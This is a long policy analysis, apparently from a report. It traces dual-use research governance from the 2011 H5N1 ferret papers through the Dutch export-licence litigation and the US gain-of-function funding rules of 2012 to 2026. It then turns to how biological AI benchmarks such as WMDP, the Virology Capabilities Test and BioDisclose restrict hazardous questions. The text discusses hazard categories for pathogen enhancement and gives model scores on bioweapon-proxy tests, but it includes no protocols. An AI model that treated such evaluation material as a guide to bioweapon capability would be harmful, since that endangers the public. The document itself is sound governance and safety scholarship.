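Fouchier also had to deal with his own government. *Gain-of-Function Debate* (van der Bruggen, 2015) reports that the American debate had surprised the Dutch authorities, who saw an export licence as the only instrument available. In March 2012, committees of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament, questioned three members of the government about whether the findings should be published.

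European Union Regulation 428/2009 required a licence to send listed technology outside the EU, including technology related to highly pathogenic bird flu viruses of the H5 type. It exempted information in the public domain and basic scientific research. In April 2012 the Dutch government announced that neither exemption applied and that Fouchier needed a licence to send his manuscript to *Science*. Exporting it without a licence was punishable by up to six years in prison or a fine of €78,000. Enemark describes the demand as the first of its kind in Europe.

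The government discussed the benefits and risks with scientists and security experts at a closed meeting in The Hague. Fouchier applied for the licence under protest, and on April 27 Henk Bleker, the official responsible for foreign trade, approved the export. He said he had weighed freedom of research, health and safety, and had considered the NSABB's advice and the American government's decision to follow it. By then the journal and the board had seen an earlier version of the manuscript in the United States, so the licence requirement could not have kept the findings inside the EU.

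In a letter published in the Tweede Kamer's *Vogelpestcrisis (Aviaire influenza)* (2012), ministers later acknowledged that the Netherlands had no detailed rules for handling dual-use research at the application, experiment or publication stage.

Erasmus Medical Center filed a formal objection to the licence requirement, which the government rejected in December 2012. In the district court in Haarlem, Fouchier's lawyer argued that the work was exempt because the methods were already in the public domain and because it was basic research, meant only to understand how the virus could spread between mammals. The court rejected both arguments on September 20, 2013. It read the exemptions narrowly because it thought the regulation gave priority to stopping the spread of weapons.

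The court rejected the public-domain exemption because the study went beyond known methods, and it took *Science*'s willingness to publish the study as a sign that it was new. That reasoning would make the exemption nearly useless for a first publication, since journals look for new findings. The court also rejected the basic-research exemption, because producing an airborne virus was a practical goal and individual researchers could not decide for themselves whether their work was basic. If they could, the court reasoned, states would struggle to meet their duty under a United Nations resolution to prevent the spread of biological weapons. CIDRAP News' *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings* noted that the ruling meant similar H5N1 studies in the Netherlands would also need a permit.

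Erasmus appealed, and in June 2015 the appeal court in Amsterdam annulled the district court's decision on procedural grounds. The judges held that Erasmus had suffered no damage that a court needed to remedy, because it had applied for a licence and received it. They did not decide whether the research was basic or applied, or whether the EU regulation covered the manuscript. The district court's decision had been the only judicial ruling on those questions, and no other ruling replaced it.

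That October the health minister, Edith Schippers, told the Tweede Kamer (2015) that the judgment left the export control system in place. She said researchers working with dangerous pathogens must check whether they need a licence before publishing. Van der Bruggen had told a meeting in August that the legal basis for licensing publications remained unclear. The regulation still applied, but nobody knew how much academic research it covered. Under the appeal court's reasoning, a scientist who wanted to find out might have to be refused a licence, or publish without one and risk prosecution.

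The Dutch government had the power to stop a paper, which American officials lacked, but it could only allow full publication or refuse the export. Enemark therefore proposed a permit for targeted export, which would let a scientist send complete findings to a list of named people submitted with the application. A journal editor could supply a letter confirming that reviewers were satisfied with the science. The government would pay the direct cost of sending the material.

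Enemark's scheme has a practical way of choosing readers, in which the scientist proposes them and the government approves them. It is weaker on confidentiality, because the government would also send the findings to diplomats from every country in the Biological Weapons Convention. Enemark wanted this disclosure to show that nobody was hiding a weapons programme, but it would give the details to far more people than the approved readers, including officials of governments that the Australia Group's members may not trust with the same technology.

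### The botulinum toxin report, 2013

In October 2013 scientists at California's health department reported a new strain of *Clostridium botulinum*, the bacterium that produces botulinum toxin. They believed no known antidote worked against the new strain's toxin. According to the National Academies, they published their discovery in the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* but withheld the genetic information. David Relman, who later argued for restricting some life-science research, wrote a commentary on the decision for the same journal.

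No law or federal order required the scientists to withhold the sequence. They had more control than Fouchier or the milk-supply researchers because they chose to withhold it themselves before publication, and the journal agreed. They also had a specific reason that might be temporary, since they could release the sequence once someone found an effective treatment.

Because the discoverers withheld the sequence, outside scientists could not compare the toxin's genetic code with those of known types and had to rely on the discoverers' account of how different it was. Other laboratories also could not use the sequence to search their own collections for the same strain.

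Later tests showed that existing antitoxin could block the toxin. That result became public in June 2015, about 20 months after the first report, and removed the main reason for secrecy. The scientists were not necessarily wrong to withhold the sequence, given what they knew in 2013. But any rule that keeps findings secret until a treatment exists may delay the discovery that one already does, because fewer people can examine the findings.

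### Redaction or publication

Supporters of redaction wanted to make misuse harder, even if they could not make it impossible. David Franz, a member of the NSABB, worried about giving "amateurs" or terrorists information that could do great harm. Fouchier and two colleagues replied that people with bad intentions did not need the paper, because methods for creating similar viruses were already in print. Enemark answers this well by pointing out that finding scattered information and fitting it together takes time and skill, and a paper that has already done so may save an attacker both.

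Written instructions are only part of what an attacker needs, however. Enemark cites Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's finding that weapons programmes depend heavily on organisation and management, which do not transfer easily between places, so a group might read every step and still fail in the laboratory. This makes publication less dangerous than it first appears, especially when readers are untrained, but it could still help a skilled team that lacks only one result.

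Publication also carries a risk of accidents. Laboratories with weaker safety practices may repeat the work from a paper's full instructions and release the virus by mistake. The NSABB was concerned about this in 2011, though less than about deliberate misuse. Redaction may reduce the number of laboratories that try, but it does not reduce the risk of an accident at the original laboratory, which already has the virus.

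The danger of the bird flu virus itself was also uncertain. Fouchier's paper reported that none of the ferrets infected through the air had died, and virologists disagreed about how the virus would behave in people. If it was milder than first feared, publishing the details was less risky but, as Enemark points out, also less valuable for preventing a severe pandemic, so this evidence did not clearly favour either side.

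Michael Imperiale, later Relman's co-author, argued that when the risks of publishing are uncertain, scientists who want to publish should have to show that those risks are insignificant. Enemark thinks that is too cautious, partly because a pandemic eventually ends and governments can reduce its effects, whereas some environmental damage is irreversible. That is a weak reason, since the deaths a pandemic causes are permanent. A stronger objection to Imperiale's rule is that withholding findings could also cause deaths if it delays a vaccine or leaves health officials unable to recognise a dangerous strain.

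Redaction without a way to share the missing details seems the hardest option to defend. It keeps honest researchers from checking and using the work, while a capable attacker may still find another route. David Resnik defended a redacted bird flu paper as a compromise between science and security, which it might have been with a working system for giving researchers access. Editors doubted that such a system would appear. Daniel Patrone and colleagues surveyed 127 editors in 27 countries and predicted that editors would resist withholding dangerous papers unless someone could identify the legitimate readers and get the information to them.

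AI evaluators may be able to make this compromise more easily. Removing a paper's methods takes away much of its scientific value, but a developer can withhold an answer key and still publish how it built the test, how it graded the answers and what the model scored. An outside reviewer would still need to see the key.

Even editors willing to act may not recognise a dangerous paper. Imperiale told the National Academies committee that editors and reviewers lack the right training, and that funding agencies should identify risky projects at the start. By the time a manuscript reaches a journal, its authors may have spent years on the work and need the publication for their careers. The committee found that intervening early is more appropriate than waiting until publication and likely to be more effective.

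## 2012 to 2026: funding conditions, from dual-use research of concern to the ban on dangerous gain-of-function work

In March 2012, while two journals were still holding the bird flu papers, the White House issued the first of several policies meant to identify such projects earlier, when an agency could still change the experiment or refuse to pay for it. These policies work mainly through the terms of grants and contracts, which scientists and universities accept when they take federal money. The government's main penalty is to withdraw that money.

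The phrase "gain of function" covers far more than the research that worries people. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025), it refers to any genetic mutation that gives an organism a new or enhanced ability, and such changes often occur naturally. Yeast altered to make insulin, for example, has gained a function. The policies deal with the small share of this research that might make a pathogen more dangerous.

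### Four policies in twelve years

| Policy | Work it covered | Who identified the work | Who reviewed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Seven kinds of experiment with 15 agents and toxins | The funding agency | The funding agency, with the institution |
| 2014 | The same experiments and agents | The lead scientist | A committee at the institution, then the funding agency |
| 2017 | Work expected to create, transfer or use an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen | The funding agency | A panel at HHS |
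| 2024 | Nine kinds of outcome with a longer list of agents, plus pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential | The lead scientist | A committee at the institution, the funding agency and, for pandemic pathogens, a department-level panel |

The 2012 policy defined dual-use research of concern (DURC) as life-science research whose results someone could directly misapply to threaten public health, agriculture, the environment or national security. A project needed special oversight only if it met that definition, used one of 15 listed agents or toxins, and might produce one of seven effects. The list included the anthrax and plague bacteria, Ebola virus and highly pathogenic bird flu. The effects included making an agent more harmful, more transmissible or resistant to treatment.

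Agencies searched their own portfolios for such projects and worked out a risk mitigation plan with each institution. A plan could change an experiment's design, add security, or specify what the researchers would publish, when, and how widely they would distribute it. If no plan reduced the risk enough, the agency could ask for voluntary redaction, classify the research, or refuse or end funding. Because redaction was voluntary, the policy stayed consistent with the 1985 directive, NSDD-189. But a scientist who hoped for another grant from the agency might have found the request hard to refuse.

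The 2014 policy, which took effect in September 2015, gave institutions much of this work. Lead scientists had to tell a review committee at their institution about any research with the 15 agents. If the committee found that a project was DURC, the institution had 30 days to notify the funding agency and 90 days to submit a draft plan. The plan had to cover how the researchers would communicate their results. The policy also covered privately funded work with the 15 agents at any institution that took federal money for life-science research.

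The closed list made the rules easy to apply but left gaps. The SARS virus was not on it, so a scientist could make that virus more transmissible without triggering either policy. In October 2014, after federal laboratories mishandled anthrax, bird flu and smallpox samples, the White House stopped new funding for gain-of-function research on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. The pause lasted until December 2017, when HHS adopted a framework for "potential pandemic pathogens", based on guidance the White House had issued that January.

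That framework covered enhanced pathogens that were likely to be both highly virulent and highly transmissible in people, without listing specific agents. It excluded surveillance and vaccine development. Before HHS funded work that the framework covered, a panel judged it against eight criteria. One was that no equally effective and safer method could answer the same question. Another required that the researchers be expected to communicate the results responsibly, and the funding agency could set conditions on how they did so.

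By early 2023 the panel had reviewed three projects, including further bird flu research by the Wisconsin and Rotterdam groups whose papers had caused the dispute in 2011. HHS did not announce that it had approved this research, and the approval became public when *Science* reported it in 2019. HHS also kept the reviewers' names private. Outsiders could not tell how well the panel had weighed the risks. They also could not tell how many projects should have reached it, because the agency that wanted to fund a project decided whether to refer it.

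The best-known failure of a funding condition involved an NIH grant for coronavirus research to EcoHealth Alliance, a New York nonprofit that passed some of the money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology. NIH staff decided that the project did not need the panel's special review, but told EcoHealth to stop and report at once if an altered virus grew much better than the original. In 2021 NIH said that one experiment had triggered this requirement and that EcoHealth had not reported it promptly, which EcoHealth disputed. The HHS inspector general found in January 2023 that EcoHealth had submitted a progress report almost two years late and that NIH had not monitored the grant effectively. NIH has said that the viruses in the project were too distantly related to the one that causes Covid-19 to have started the pandemic. The lapse still matters because the condition depended on EcoHealth reporting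 bad news about its own project and on NIH noticing if the report didn't come.

In March 2023 the NSABB, which had advised on the bird flu papers, concluded that the 2017 definition was too narrow. The board wanted reviews to cover pathogens that scientists expected to become moderately, not just highly, transmissible or virulent. It recommended ending the blanket exclusions for surveillance and vaccine work, extending DURC oversight beyond the 15 agents, and telling the public more about the reviews. It also thought the government should find ways to oversee such research regardless of who funded it.

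The 2024 policy took up much of this advice. Category 1 covered DURC with all the select agents and some other dangerous pathogens. Category 2 covered research on pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential (PEPP), which needed review above the level of the funding agency. Institutions still had to write risk mitigation plans that dealt with communication. NIH published its own version in January 2025. West and Bohn (2025) report in *NIH's Implementation of the U.S. Government Policy on Dual Use Research* that the NIH version barred federal money for either category of research in North Korea, Iran, Russia, China, Cuba, Syria and Venezuela.

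Microbiologists had reservations about tighter oversight, but the American Society for Microbiology (ASM) urged Congress to support the 2024 policy instead of a "blanket ban" on funding gain-of-function research. It argued that a ban would deprive the military of research needed to assess biological threats.

### The order of May 2025

President Trump signed Executive Order 14292 on May 5, 2025, the day before the 2024 policy was due to take effect. The order directed agencies to suspend federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function research" until a new policy was ready, and to end funding for such research in countries of concern and countries without adequate oversight. It gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the 2024 policy. The replacement took more than 14 months, which extended the suspension into a second year.

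NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025), issued two days after the order, described the agency's immediate steps. A second notice, issued on June 18, defined dangerous gain-of-function research as work that could cause disease by making a pathogen or toxin more harmful or more transmissible, according to the University of Maine's *Biosafety* (2025). The order's own definition also listed seven outcomes and required that the research could have significant consequences for society. NIH gave institutions 12 days, until June 30, to search their projects for work that met the definition.

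The 2014 pause had named three groups of viruses, but in 2025 any pathogen could qualify, and scientists had to make the judgment quickly. By late July NIH had suspended dozens of grants, according to the American Institute of Biological Sciences, which joined 40 other organisations in a protest letter to the agency's director. The signatories argued that the suspensions held back treatments and diagnostic tests. They included, according to ASM's list, TB Alliance and Stop TB USA, which work on tuberculosis, a disease that already kills more than a million people a year. Research groups have an interest in keeping their grants, but the letter is still some evidence that a definition aimed at future pandemics had affected work on current diseases.

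### What the 2026 policy prohibits

The White House approved the current policy on July 20, 2026, and released it on July 28. It prohibits federal funding for research with a biological agent that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, if the research could also have "significant negative societal consequences". These are the outcomes:

1. Making the agent more harmful. This includes creating "mirror organisms", hypothetical life forms built from mirror-image versions of ordinary biological molecules.
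2. Weakening a beneficial immune response to the agent, or a vaccine against it.
3. Making the agent resist useful drugs or other measures, or helping it evade detection.
4. Making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread.
5. Changing which hosts or tissues it can infect.
6. Making people, animals or plants more susceptible.
7. Recreating an eradicated or extinct agent.

The list closely follows the seven effects in the 2012 policy, but that policy's list of 15 agents is gone. Cobb (2026), in *Washington Update*, describes the change as a shift in focus from a limited set of regulated pathogens to the potential consequences of the research. The new definition of a biological agent covers almost any microorganism, toxin or infectious material that can harm a living thing, spoil food or water, or damage equipment. That includes many organisms that no government has treated as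 a weapons risk.

The requirement about consequences therefore has to separate dangerous research from ordinary microbiology. The policy gives examples, such as a surge in hospital admissions that overwhelms the health system or the loss of trade in an important crop. But the research only has to be capable of such a result, and the policy doesn't say how likely the result must be, so two careful scientists could disagree about the same proposal.

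A second category, "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research, covers work that could produce one of the outcomes but has not been shown to meet the full definition. An agency can fund this work after an independent body reviews it. An outcome counts as potential only if scientists with relevant expertise would generally expect it with a "non-trivial likelihood". The policy excludes outcomes that are technically possible but highly unlikely.

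The boundary between the two categories is needlessly hard to follow. The policy's table allows potential dangerous gain-of-function research after review, but under the policy's definition, a risk mitigation plan is not a way to allow either kind of research. This most likely means that the plan must change a project until nobody expects it to produce a dangerous result. Agencies will have to make that clear, because a scientist who picks the wrong category could lose funding.

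The 2026 policy also drops a qualification from the 2012 policy, which covered work that weakened immunity or a vaccine only if the work had no clinical or agricultural justification. Under a footnote in the new policy, reviewers should weigh any contribution to medical countermeasures, and the main text allows the development of essential medical products. These provisions may protect the same research, but they leave more to the reviewer's judgment.

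### Who has to attest, and who can overrule them

Each proposal for federal life-science funding goes through these steps:

1. The lead scientist decides whether the work meets either definition and attests to the answer in writing.
2. If it might, the scientist and a review committee at the institution make an initial analysis of the risks and benefits before applying. The committee needs at least five qualified members without conflicts of interest.
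3. A designated official at the institution certifies that the application is accurate and truthful.
4. The funding agency checks the attestations for proposals it is considering, and looks for risky work that the applicants missed.
5. If the agency wants to fund potential dangerous gain-of-function research, the scientist and the committee write a full risk-benefit assessment and a risk mitigation plan.
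6. The independent third-party review body studies both and makes a recommendation, within 90 days where practicable. The agency then decides.

After receiving funding, scientists must keep checking whether their project has become dangerous gain-of-function research. If it may have, they must stop immediately and notify the institution and the agency within 24 hours. The committee must also review the plan at least once a year.

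Federal agencies set up the review body, so it is independent of the scientist and the university but not of the government. Its members are officials and outside experts in fields that include microbiology, cybersecurity, ethics and law enforcement. It must provide their names, confirm that they have no conflicts of interest and publish an annual report on its recommendations, which is more openness than HHS allowed under the 2017 framework. The body can also hear from intelligence and defence agencies, whose information might change a decision that looks safe on scientific grounds alone.

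Agency heads can ask for a faster review if the expected benefits exceed the risks and the work either responds directly to a declared health or agricultural emergency or is critical to national security. The body must have procedures for finishing these reviews within 30 days.

The system depends heavily on scientists attesting that their work is harmless, so the review body may audit up to 25 percent of these negative attestations each year. It would also comply if it audited none. Every life-science proposal needs an attestation, even on subjects far removed from pandemics, so checking close to a quarter of them would be an enormous job for a single panel. A smaller sample chosen by risk would probably find more mistakes, but the policy describes the audits as random.

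An agency can punish a violation by cutting off current funding immediately and barring the scientist or institution from federal life-science money for up to five years. It can also treat one employee's violation as a violation by the whole institution. The policy makes compliance "material" to the government's decision to pay, a term from the False Claims Act. Under that Act, the government, or a whistleblower on its behalf, can sue for three times the loss caused by a knowingly false claim. The Act does not cover honest mistakes, but it counts reckless disregard of the truth as knowledge. The policy's own penalties can also apply to a scientist who fails to recognise and report an unexpected dangerous result, so they could punish a poor judgment made in good faith.

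### Information as a possible harm

Under the 2026 policy, the significant negative effects of research can include an "information hazard", so an agency can count harm from what readers might learn from the results as well as from what might escape from the laboratory. Scientists must consider "informational" and "epistemic" risks when they classify their work, although the policy defines neither term.

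A risk mitigation plan can limit how researchers share information, and it may require them to alert a journal before submitting a manuscript. If the journal asks about covered research, the authors must describe their precautions and any measures the funder required for handling information. The policy suggests that journals consider stricter review for such manuscripts but cannot require them to.

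The 2012 policy listed the steps an agency could take if a plan failed, from requesting a redaction to classifying the work. The 2026 policy has no such list, and it does not specify who decides whether a result is too hazardous to share, how a scientist can appeal, who may see the withheld material or when a restriction ends. Institutions also have a general duty to avoid releasing information that compromises national security or the safety of research, whether or not a project has a plan.

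These provisions fit awkwardly with NSDD-189. There is little conflict if a plan only requires authors to notify an editor, but an agency that used a plan to withhold a university laboratory's unclassified results would need to show that a statute allows it. The policy cites a law about updating the oversight of research, but it is unclear whether that law authorizes such restrictions. A scientist who accepted one could also lose the export-control exclusion for fundamental research. In its summary of the policy, the United States Government lists "safeguarding knowledge related to high-risk experiments" among the aims but denies any intention to impede publication. Agencies could reconcile the two by restricting only a few details in a few projects, but the text does not limit them to that.

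### Research done only on a computer

The 2024 policy encouraged but did not require institutions to oversee computer models that could directly enable someone to design a dangerous pathogen. The 2026 policy does not cover computational work, even the design of new biological agents, unless a country, institution or individual of concern is involved or the proposal includes making the agent in a laboratory.

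This applies the control when a design becomes a living thing. There are good reasons for that, since a digital sequence cannot infect anyone and the same design software serves drug and vaccine research. But a harmful design can be dangerous to publish even if its designers never build it. The prohibition covers research "with a biological agent", so the language about information hazards does not seem to apply to a project that produces only files. The White House science office is to convene a group of agencies to monitor work that combines biology with AI, but the policy sets no deadline for the group and gives it no power to stop a project.

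A federally funded project to write biology questions for AI models would normally be computational, and the researchers could attest that it creates no dangerous agent. The answer key might still be hazardous, but under this policy they could post it online without the review body seeing it, though export law or the terms of their grant might restrict them.

Foreign partners would matter more than the contents of the key. The policy bars federal funding for any life-science research in a country of concern, and for research elsewhere abroad by an institution or individual of concern. NIH's 2025 rules had applied only to the two risky categories. A harmless project on soil bacteria in a country of concern would now be ineligible, and so would a computational one. Because the bar covers only research abroad, it does not by itself exclude a foreign scientist at an American university.

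If research in other countries might threaten health or security, the funding agency assesses it and decides whether local oversight is adequate. British or Canadian specialists could therefore take part in a federally funded test if the agency is satisfied with their country's rules.

### The deadlines of late 2026

The policy gave agencies 90 days, until October 18, 2026, to establish the review body, and 120 days, until November 17, to publish lists of entities of concern and guidance for institutions. An earlier passage allows 180 days for the guidance, but NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) uses the shorter period.

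It is unclear whether agencies met either deadline. In early September, NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page still described potential dangerous gain-of-function research as paused until the agency issued its own requirements. On November 17, the day the guidance was due, Jones Day (2026) published a summary of the policy that mentioned neither guidance nor a working review body. That omission is weak evidence of a delay, because a law firm's short summary could easily leave out a recent announcement.

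The dates matter to scientists whose grants have been frozen since 2025 because, according to NIH, the suspension ends only when agencies have issued their guidance and the review mechanisms exist. Agencies can then process the suspended projects under the new rules. If the review body is set up late, research that it might eventually approve would stay paused for longer.

Institutions have until January 16, 2027, to appoint an official contact, form review committees, train researchers and write procedures for identifying risky work. Agencies should put the new compliance terms into every life-science award by the same date. Even if the guidance arrived on time, institutions had only 60 days to act on it. One passage of the policy requires a committee only at institutions that propose or support potential dangerous gain-of-function research, but another requires one at every institution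 with any federal life-science funding. A small college with federal funding to study plants might therefore need a committee under the second passage but not the first.

### The case for the ban, and the objections

The administration mainly argues that some experiments are too dangerous to do at all, whatever scientists might learn from them. Earlier policies rested on the assumption that the right precautions could usually make a project acceptable. In *Announcement*, his statement as NIH director, Bhattacharya (2026) called the policy the first explicit government-wide prohibition on dangerous gain-of-function research. Officials also said it would restore public trust and combine several complex, subjective policies into "a single, clear standard".

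The case for prohibition is strongest for a narrow class of work, in which an accident with a highly transmissible virus could kill people all over the world who had no say in the experiment. Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist who has long opposed such research, distinguishes between studying dangerous viruses that already exist and making new ones. In *Headwinds and harm*, he defends research on natural viruses, citing an Andes hantavirus outbreak on a cruise ship, where earlier research let scientists tell the public how the virus spreads. He then challenges supporters of riskier work to name one case in which making a virus more dangerous helped produce a test, drug or vaccine.

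That challenge is fair, and defenders of gain-of-function research often answer it with examples from the much broader field. But it also makes the policy's breadth harder to justify. A scientist developing a new antibiotic needs to know how bacteria become resistant to it, and resistance to a useful drug is one of the seven outcomes. The exemption for essential medical products may cover such research. Wain-Hobson's distinction between natural and enhanced viruses would be easier to apply if the policy named the kinds of pathogen it is meant to cover.

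ASM (2026) said it supports strong oversight but objected that the policy defines its categories broadly and would leave the country less able to respond to outbreaks. Its strategy chief, Allen Segal, said in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the government should invest in safer facilities and training. Better facilities would reduce accidents but do little about the government's other concern, deliberate misuse of published results.

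In Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026), infection-control consultant Brenna Doran asked what gap another committee would fill. Part of the answer is that the definitions then in use missed risky work, as the NSABB found in 2023. The 2024 policy was written to close much of that gap, but the government replaced it before anyone could see how well it worked.

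The 2026 policy is only partly the single standard it is claimed to be. It replaces four funding policies but leaves the select-agent and export rules in force. NIH is also rewriting its biosafety rules and took comments on a draft until October 19, 2026. Universities have to follow all of these at once. The new definition may be shorter than the old lists, but it requires every biologist to predict the social consequences of an experiment, which seems at least as subjective as checking whether a pathogen is on a list.

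### How funding conditions answer the five questions

Funding conditions have changed more than once who decides whether a project is risky. In 2012 agencies looked for risky projects, but since 2014 scientists have mostly made the first decision about their own work. They know it best, but they also want the grant, so attestations and audits are a reasonable response. AI developers who classify their own test data would face a similar conflict of interest. A definition based on outcomes would suit test data better than a list of topics, because a harmless question and a dangerous one may concern the same virus. It would have to be much more specific than the 2026 definition, perhaps with worked examples that only reviewers can see.

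The policies have never created a standing system for approving readers. A plan can limit who receives a result, but each project must make its own arrangements, without a shared background check or list of approved people. Committee members may sign non-disclosure agreements. A 90-day review would be too slow for most AI tests. Even the 30-day procedure could take up most of the testing period, and a routine product launch would be unlikely to qualify for it.

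Foreign experts can take part unless the bar on countries and entities of concern covers them, which is a simpler test than an export licence for a named person. A plan can require strong cybersecurity, but the policy does not create an exemption from the Freedom of Information Act, even though agencies will hold assessments that describe exactly why a project is dangerous. Agencies promise to treat reports on privately funded research as proprietary business information where appropriate, which may help a company more than a university.

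The harm to legitimate research is hard to estimate before the system is running. Most scientists will only have to sign a form, although a mistake on it could have serious consequences. The greater harm may be that scientists avoid some research because they cannot predict how a reviewer will classify it.

The policy's largest gap is privately funded research. If an institution takes federal life-science funds, its scientists must evaluate all their life-science research, and each year the institution must report to its main federal funder any dangerous or potentially dangerous work that other sources fund. The policy urges the institution to stop privately funded dangerous work but does not prohibit it. A company with no federal funding doesn't have to report such work, though the government warns that failing to adopt similar oversight could affect its eligibility for future grants and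 contracts. An interagency group is to explore rules for private research, but a general prohibition would need an act of Congress.

AI developers usually pay for their own tests, and many could do without a federal biology grant, so the threat of losing one would have little effect on them. Losing a large government contract might matter more. An agency could also attach conditions to something a developer wants, such as a set of hazardous test questions written by government scientists, but it would have no comparable leverage over questions that the developer wrote and paid for itself.

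## 2023 to 2026: how biological test data for AI are kept and shared

When a developer pays for its own biological tests, the people who write and run them largely decide what happens to the results. Since 2023, their choices have ranged from full publication to near-total secrecy.

### WMDP, a public test built from proxies

By 2023 leading developers had started testing whether their models could help with a biological attack, and they kept many of the details private. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) argued in *The WMDP Benchmark* that this secrecy held back other scientists who wanted to measure or reduce the danger. They released the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry that cost more than $200,000 to develop.

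Specialists first set out the stages an attacker might go through. They then wrote questions about knowledge that comes before, is closely related to or forms part of something hazardous. They aimed for material more specialised than textbook biology but well short of instructions for a weapon.

The team removed sensitive material in stages. Experts flagged any question that worried them, and the team dropped it at once. Two more experts then judged each question in biology and chemistry, the subjects that had caused the most concern. The team and outside lawyers also assessed publication under both sets of export rules. *The WMDP Benchmark*, the Center for AI Safety's announcement of an earlier version with 4,157 questions, says the project kept questions that reviewers thought especially hazardous out of the public set.

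The team used those private questions to check the proxies. It was developing an "unlearning" method, which alters a trained model so that it loses particular knowledge. The method cut the biology score of the model Yi-34B from 75.3 percent to 30.7 percent, where guessing would give 25 percent. The model's score on a general-knowledge test fell only from 72.6 to 70.6 percent, although the method also removed a lot of ordinary virology. The Center for AI Safety reported that unlearning the public material also removed knowledge of the private questions. That is good evidence that the proxies track the hazard, but nobody outside the project can repeat the check without the private questions.

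Li and colleagues explain that a model with a low WMDP score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker. A high score does not show that a model is dangerous, because the model may still be unable to put separate facts together in the right order.

WMDP became less useful as models improved. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) added human scores to the results that Google DeepMind had published for Gemini 2.5 Pro on six chemical and biological tests, which included WMDP questions. The model beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. Once a model does that well, developers can no longer use WMDP to rule out a danger and need harder tests.

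### The Virology Capabilities Test

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is the best known of the harder tests. The nonprofit SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety published a description of the test and results in April 2025, but did not post the full set of questions. Each question describes a laboratory experiment, often with a photograph, and asks what went wrong or what to do next. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* reports that 57 expert virologists helped develop the test's 322 questions.

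The test is hard partly because a model must pick every correct statement in a list and the questions cover practical knowledge that is difficult to find online. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1 percent on questions in their own specialities, according to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*. OpenAI's o1 scored 35 percent and its successor, o3, 44 percent. TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development* gives 48 percent for Claude Opus 4.5. In April 2026 SecureBio tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which scored 52.0 percent, higher than any human expert who had taken the test.

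The VCT is also a proxy test, because it excludes overtly hazardous material. Contamination is therefore probably a stronger reason than hazard to keep its questions private.

*Latest from the FMF*, published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says the questions are available to safety teams, regulators and academic researchers who work on AI and biological safety. It does not explain how applicants are checked or what recipients must do to protect the file. SecureBio said in an undated project note that it would not make a test of practical laboratory questions open access. It kept the right to publish none of the test, publish part of it, or give access under conditions that depended on the request. This flexibility suits a small organisation that knows most of the people asking, but a researcher it doesn't know cannot tell in advance whether a request will succeed.

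*BioDisclose* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether models give out dangerous biomedical details under pressure, has more explicit terms. It keeps its unredacted high-risk prompts and most serious responses out of public repositories. Applicants for access must state their purpose, their institution and how they will handle the data. They must also agree not to pass the material on, reproduce sensitive parts in public or use it to make a model more capable. An approved applicant may get only the part needed for the stated research. The terms depend heavily on what applicants say about themselves, and the remedy for a broken promise is unclear.

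AI developers use the VCT even though access to it is restricted. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all reported results on some version of it in spring 2025. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) says that a programming model scored roughly level with human experts. By November 2026 the *Beam Model Technical Report* described the full set as 279 questions, which suggests that someone had revised or shortened it. Beam's developers used only the 107 questions without images, on which experts scored 21.1 percent, and warned against treating the result as a score on the whole test.

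### What the newer tests measure

SecureBio has since built several tests that cover more than virology. These are the ones it used on the pre-release GPT-5.5:

| Test | What it measures | Result for GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Troubleshooting virology experiments | 52.0% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Practical work with pathogens that experts consider a high concern for misuse | 64.7% |
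| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Methods that any molecular biology laboratory needs | 56.2% |
| World Class Bio | Rare knowledge that only a handful of experts have | 53.2% |
| ABC-Bench | Three computer-based tasks related to steps on a path to harm | Above the median expert |
| ABLE | Nine tasks in protein design with specialised AI tools | Hard to judge, because the model often refused |

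ABC-Bench and ABLE test models as "agents", which can run software and use other tools instead of only answering questions. *ABC-Bench* (2026) recommends that the tasks in such tests correspond to successive steps towards harm, so that the results together indicate how far a model could get. It also recommends that test designers minimise information hazards. These aims partly conflict, because tasks that cover the whole path give more information to attackers as well as to evaluators.

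Agent tests also produce more sensitive records than multiple-choice tests do. A model's answers to a multiple-choice test such as WMDP are a list of letters, which an evaluator could safely publish. An agent's transcript may contain working code, search results and a finished design, and the evaluator might have to withhold most of it.

### A laboratory trial that could be published

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of whether using AI models helps novices succeed at laboratory work, which question-and-answer tests cannot show. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and leading AI models, with the models' safety classifiers switched off, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants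 attempted five tasks that together resembled the steps for making a virus from a known genetic sequence.

The main measure was whether participants completed all three core tasks. Four people with AI help did so (5.2 percent), as did five without it (6.6 percent), which was not a significant difference. In the AI group, 68.8 percent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3 percent in the other group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The researchers also pooled all the tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance, and estimated that AI help made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, and a value below 1 would mean that AI help made success less likely.

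These results are less reassuring than they first appear. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The models are also more than a year old. But the trial does show that a model can score well on benchmarks and still give beginners little practical help. The researchers had chosen models that did well on tests such as the VCT, yet participants rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

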